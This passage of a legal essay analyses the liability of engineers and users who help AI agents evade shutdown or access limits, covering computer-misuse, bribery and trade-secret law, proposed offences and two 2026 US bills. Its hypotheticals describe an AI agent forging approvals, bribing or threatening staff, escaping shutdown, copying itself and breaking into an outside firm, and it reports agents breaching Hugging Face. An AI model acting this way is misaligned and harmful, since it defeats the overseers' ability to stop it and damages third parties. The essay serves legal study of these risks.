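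The damage offences don't fit her well either. The Act punishes people who knowingly send a command and intentionally cause damage by it, but none of the five intended any damage. It also punishes reckless damage, but only by someone who intentionally got into the damaged computer without authorisation. Here the agent got into the outside firm's system. A prosecutor could treat the agent's entry as hers under the federal rule on willfully causing an act, but only if she had meant the agent to get in.

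The paid engineer may therefore have committed no federal computer crime, but she could still be charged under state law. California's Penal Code, for example, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer and alter data on it without permission.

English law is stricter with insiders. In a 1999 extradition case about an American Express employee who had accessed customer accounts outside her assigned work, the House of Lords held that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. A prosecutor could similarly argue that the engineer's permission to change approved settings did not cover this one.

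Section 3 is a better fit. It covers any unauthorised act in relation to a computer if the person knows the act is unauthorised and is at least reckless about impairing a computer or the reliability of data. The person need not have a particular computer in mind, so it doesn't matter that the engineer had never heard of the outside firm. The maximum sentence is ten years. The suspicious engineer is guilty only if she suspected strongly enough, and avoided finding out deliberately enough, for a court to treat her as knowing the act was unauthorised.

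Neither computer statute treats an engineer who was paid differently from one who was persuaded, but bribery law does. Under section 2 of the UK Bribery Act 2010, an employee commits an offence if she accepts a financial advantage intending to do her job improperly in return. The section defines the crime by what the recipient does, so she may be guilty even if the money came from an AI agent.

### Copied weights and broken contracts

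Trade-secret law is relevant if a helper copies the system itself. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The weights can be a trade secret if they are valuable because they are secret and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret, so weights that a company has published don't qualify.

The American criminal statute is meant for people like an engineer who sells a copy of the agent to a competitor. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit businesses in China and the Chinese government. An engineer who copies a retired model onto a private server because she can't bear to lose it is much harder to convict. She knows that she is copying a secret, but she may not intend anyone to benefit economically,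 and the model is not a person who could benefit in that way.

The company has an easier civil claim, because federal law lets it sue someone, whatever her motive, for acquiring a secret by improper means such as breaking a duty of secrecy. It could ask a court to order her to hand over or delete the copy, which may matter more than damages.

The engineer's state of mind matters least in contract law. If her contract forbids any extension that the safety committee has not approved, she has broken it even if she was deceived. If it only requires reasonable care, being fooled by a perfect forgery is not a breach. Any claim for breach belongs to her employer. The outside firm has no contract with her, so it would have to rely on negligence or some other wrong. Users are also bound by contracts. James would probably have broken OpenAI's terms of use if his plan to free ChatGPT had worked, and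 the obvious response would have been to close his account.

### Whether anyone has faced a charge

As of early December 2026, no one is known to have been prosecuted for helping an AI system evade its constraints. Prosecutors have charged people with crimes they committed using AI, but not with getting the system past its limits.

The closest case is a civil suit that Microsoft filed in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. Microsoft accused a group of people of using stolen customer credentials to reach its AI image service, bypassing its safety limits and selling the access to others, who made abusive images. The suit relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The stolen credentials made that claim much easier, and an insider who used her own would have a better defence. The case also differs because the defendants were using the AI for their own ends rather than helping it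 pursue its own.

The lack of prosecutions doesn't show that helping is lawful. There are few known cases of people knowingly helping an agent evade a shutdown, and an employer who discovers one may prefer to dismiss the person quietly and avoid a public trial.

### Krook's proposals

Krook thinks lawmakers should make it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails. He argues that governments could then set safety standards for developers and rely on users to leave the resulting safeguards in place. This would clarify the paid engineer's legal position in America, where she seems to have committed a crime, but it is hard to identify which one.

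Krook himself worries that such an offence would catch researchers. Testers hired by the company have permission and would be safe, but outsiders who look for faults without asking would be at risk. They may find faults that the company would prefer not to hear about. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the department can withdraw that policy, and the policy doesn't prevent companies from suing. A new offence should contain its own exception for researchers who take care to avoid harm.

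A more basic objection is that a private company's rules would become criminal law. Criminal law already enforces some private decisions, such as a homeowner's decision about who may enter her house, but an AI company's rules can determine what millions of people may ask and find out. A company could forbid its chatbot to discuss faults in the company's products, and a journalist who got the chatbot to discuss them would be a criminal. The Supreme Court raised a similar concern in *Van Buren*, noting that the government's reading of the statute might criminalize embellishing an online dating profile.

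Lawmakers could meet both objections with a narrower offence. It would cover anyone who, without permission, knowingly helps an AI system past a constraint that the law requires to protect people from serious harm, and who is aware of a serious risk to them. The colleague who gets a hospital chatbot past its message cap would not be guilty, nor would the deceived engineer or James, who seems not to have seen any danger to others. The paid engineer would be guilty if the law required the shutdown to protect other firms and she saw the danger. So would the persuaded engineer, though a court could give her a shorter sentence because of her motive. Fear of exposure would not give the threatened engineer a defence of duress, so the court would have to account for the pressure on her when sentencing.

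Krook's proposal of strict liability for commonly known risks is weaker. Someone who ignores such a risk is usually careless, so the law of negligence can already deal with her. Strict liability would also cover people who took reasonable care and were unlucky. It may be fair to make them pay compensation, particularly if they profit from the agent and can insure against the loss, but not to punish them as criminals.

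Krook compares a user who releases an AI agent to the keeper of an escaped animal, and suggests adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971. The Act has separate strict liability rules for dangerous species and for other animals, which Krook combines into a single test of whether the species is dangerous and the keeper knows it. Under the Act, a tiger's keeper is liable for the harm it does even if it had always seemed tame, while a dog's keeper is strictly liable only if, among other conditions, he knew of the trait that made it dangerous. Lawmakers who followed the Act would have to decide which rule should apply to AI agents. Krook sees a difficulty with requiring knowledge, since a user may have no way of knowing that an agent is dangerous if it misbehaves rarely and at random.

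Under either rule, the engineer would probably not be the agent's keeper. Her company owns and runs the agent, so strict liability would fall on the company, and she would be liable for her own carelessness in letting it out. That seems better than making her pay regardless of fault, because the company can pay for more safeguards and she can't.

Krook expects courts to place a duty of care on hired workers, and that duty could grow stricter as the dangers of AI agents become better known. But a worker often can't tell whether an agent or a person has hired her. A better duty would apply to any errand for a stranger and depend on warning signs in the request, such as an instruction to lie.

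The same duty would be more useful if it also applied to the platform, which can see when one account orders several errands. That would also avoid making someone who earns $25 for a job cover the losses from a robbery.

### Two bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is one of two American bills from that year on AI systems that escape human control. It would require large operators to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It applies to operators that offer others a system developed with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could fine such an operator up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders.

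The bill contains no penalty for an individual helper. But operators would have to report sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down, and the definition is not limited to interference by the system itself. If the engineer's company were large enough, her extension could count, and the company would have to report it within fifteen days of learning about it. Operators would also have to be able to suspend users who seem likely to cause such an incident, so a helper outside the company could lose her account.

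Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Their press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presented it partly as a response to that attack. But the bill might not have covered the attack. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, while the July agents were taking a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released.

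On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. Otherwise someone will have to introduce it again in the new Congress.

The other bill comes closer to covering helpers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and unveiled it on 23 September. It would ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had made safety rules. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, any person who attempts to "violate or circumvent" the bill's bans and pauses could face up to twenty years in prison.

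Someone who secretly kept a banned AI system running, or copied one, could face prosecution for circumventing the ban, but someone who extended a lawful agent's access would not. It may be hard to tell which agents a ban covers. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans. An agent that forges an approval has that capacity. If the ban covered that agent, the engineer's company would be breaking the law just by running it, and she could be helping the company to do so.

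It is less clear whether she would face prison. The sponsors' summary refers to "any person", but Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the prison sentences as applying to certain company decision-makers and to unaffiliated individuals who break the law recklessly. An engineer who makes no major decisions may not belong to either group. It would be odd if a stranger who helped a banned agent could go to prison for twenty years while an employee with better access could not, and the sponsors ought to clarify whom they mean.

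Tom's Guide describes the bill as still in committee. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over the House in January, but this bill too would have to be reintroduced.

### Stopping, warning and reporting

Whatever law applies, an engineer who has helped the agent can still affect what happens next. Suppose the paid engineer regrets helping on the first evening, a day before the agent reaches the outside firm's records. She is still to blame for selling the extension that morning. But she is more to blame for each hour she leaves the agent running, and stopping it may prevent the worst of the harm.

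The law on accomplices gives a helper an incentive to stop. Under the Model Penal Code, she is not an accomplice to an offence if, before anyone commits it, she ends her involvement and deprives her help of all effect, warns the police in time, or otherwise makes a proper effort to prevent the offence. English courts also require more than a decision to stop. In *R v Becerra* (1975), a burglar gave his companion a knife. When a tenant came to investigate, the burglar called out that they should go and climbed out of the window, and his companion stabbed the tenant to death. The Court of Appeal held that leaving was not enough to withdraw.

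A helper can sometimes withdraw from a human partner's plan by telling him clearly that she will no longer take part. An AI agent may carry on even after she tells it to stop, and her message could even prompt it to look for another way to keep running. The engineer should revoke the agent's access and check that it has stopped. If she can't stop it, she should tell somebody who can.

Withdrawing doesn't undo a crime that is already complete. Under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act, the engineer has committed the offence once she makes the unauthorised change with the required state of mind, even if no data is damaged. Reversing the change an hour later is still a good reason for a prosecutor not to charge her, or for a judge to pass a lighter sentence.

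Even an innocent helper can acquire a duty to act. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep holding a lit cigarette and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had accidentally created the danger and did nothing about it once he knew. The deceived engineer would be in a similar position if she discovered the forgery that evening and went home without telling anyone.

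She should warn the people in danger as well as her own company. If she tells the outside firm that an agent may be in its systems, the firm can disconnect its servers and perhaps lose $50,000 instead of $1 million, and she would then owe less in damages. If the firm ignored a clear warning, a court might reduce the damages she owes.

Someone who reports can lose her job, and her report gives her employer evidence against her. According to Broadband Breakfast, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a House committee in May 2025, but the committee has not yet met to amend it and vote on it. Federal trade-secret law already protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. California also protects certain safety staff at the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Neither law excuses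 the person reporting for having helped the agent.

Employers can do more than the law requires to encourage reporting. The US Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who break a rule by accident and report it within ten days to a system run by NASA, so that it learns about mistakes. A company that runs AI agents could promise not to dismiss anyone who was deceived and reported it promptly. It could also promise leniency to an employee who reports that an agent is threatening her, even if she has already given in. The promise should not cover someone who sold her access, but if she stops the agent and reports it before anyone else notices, the company should still treat her better than if she had kept quiet. Otherwise an engineer who helps an agent and regrets it that evening has little to gain by reporting it, and the agent has another day to act.
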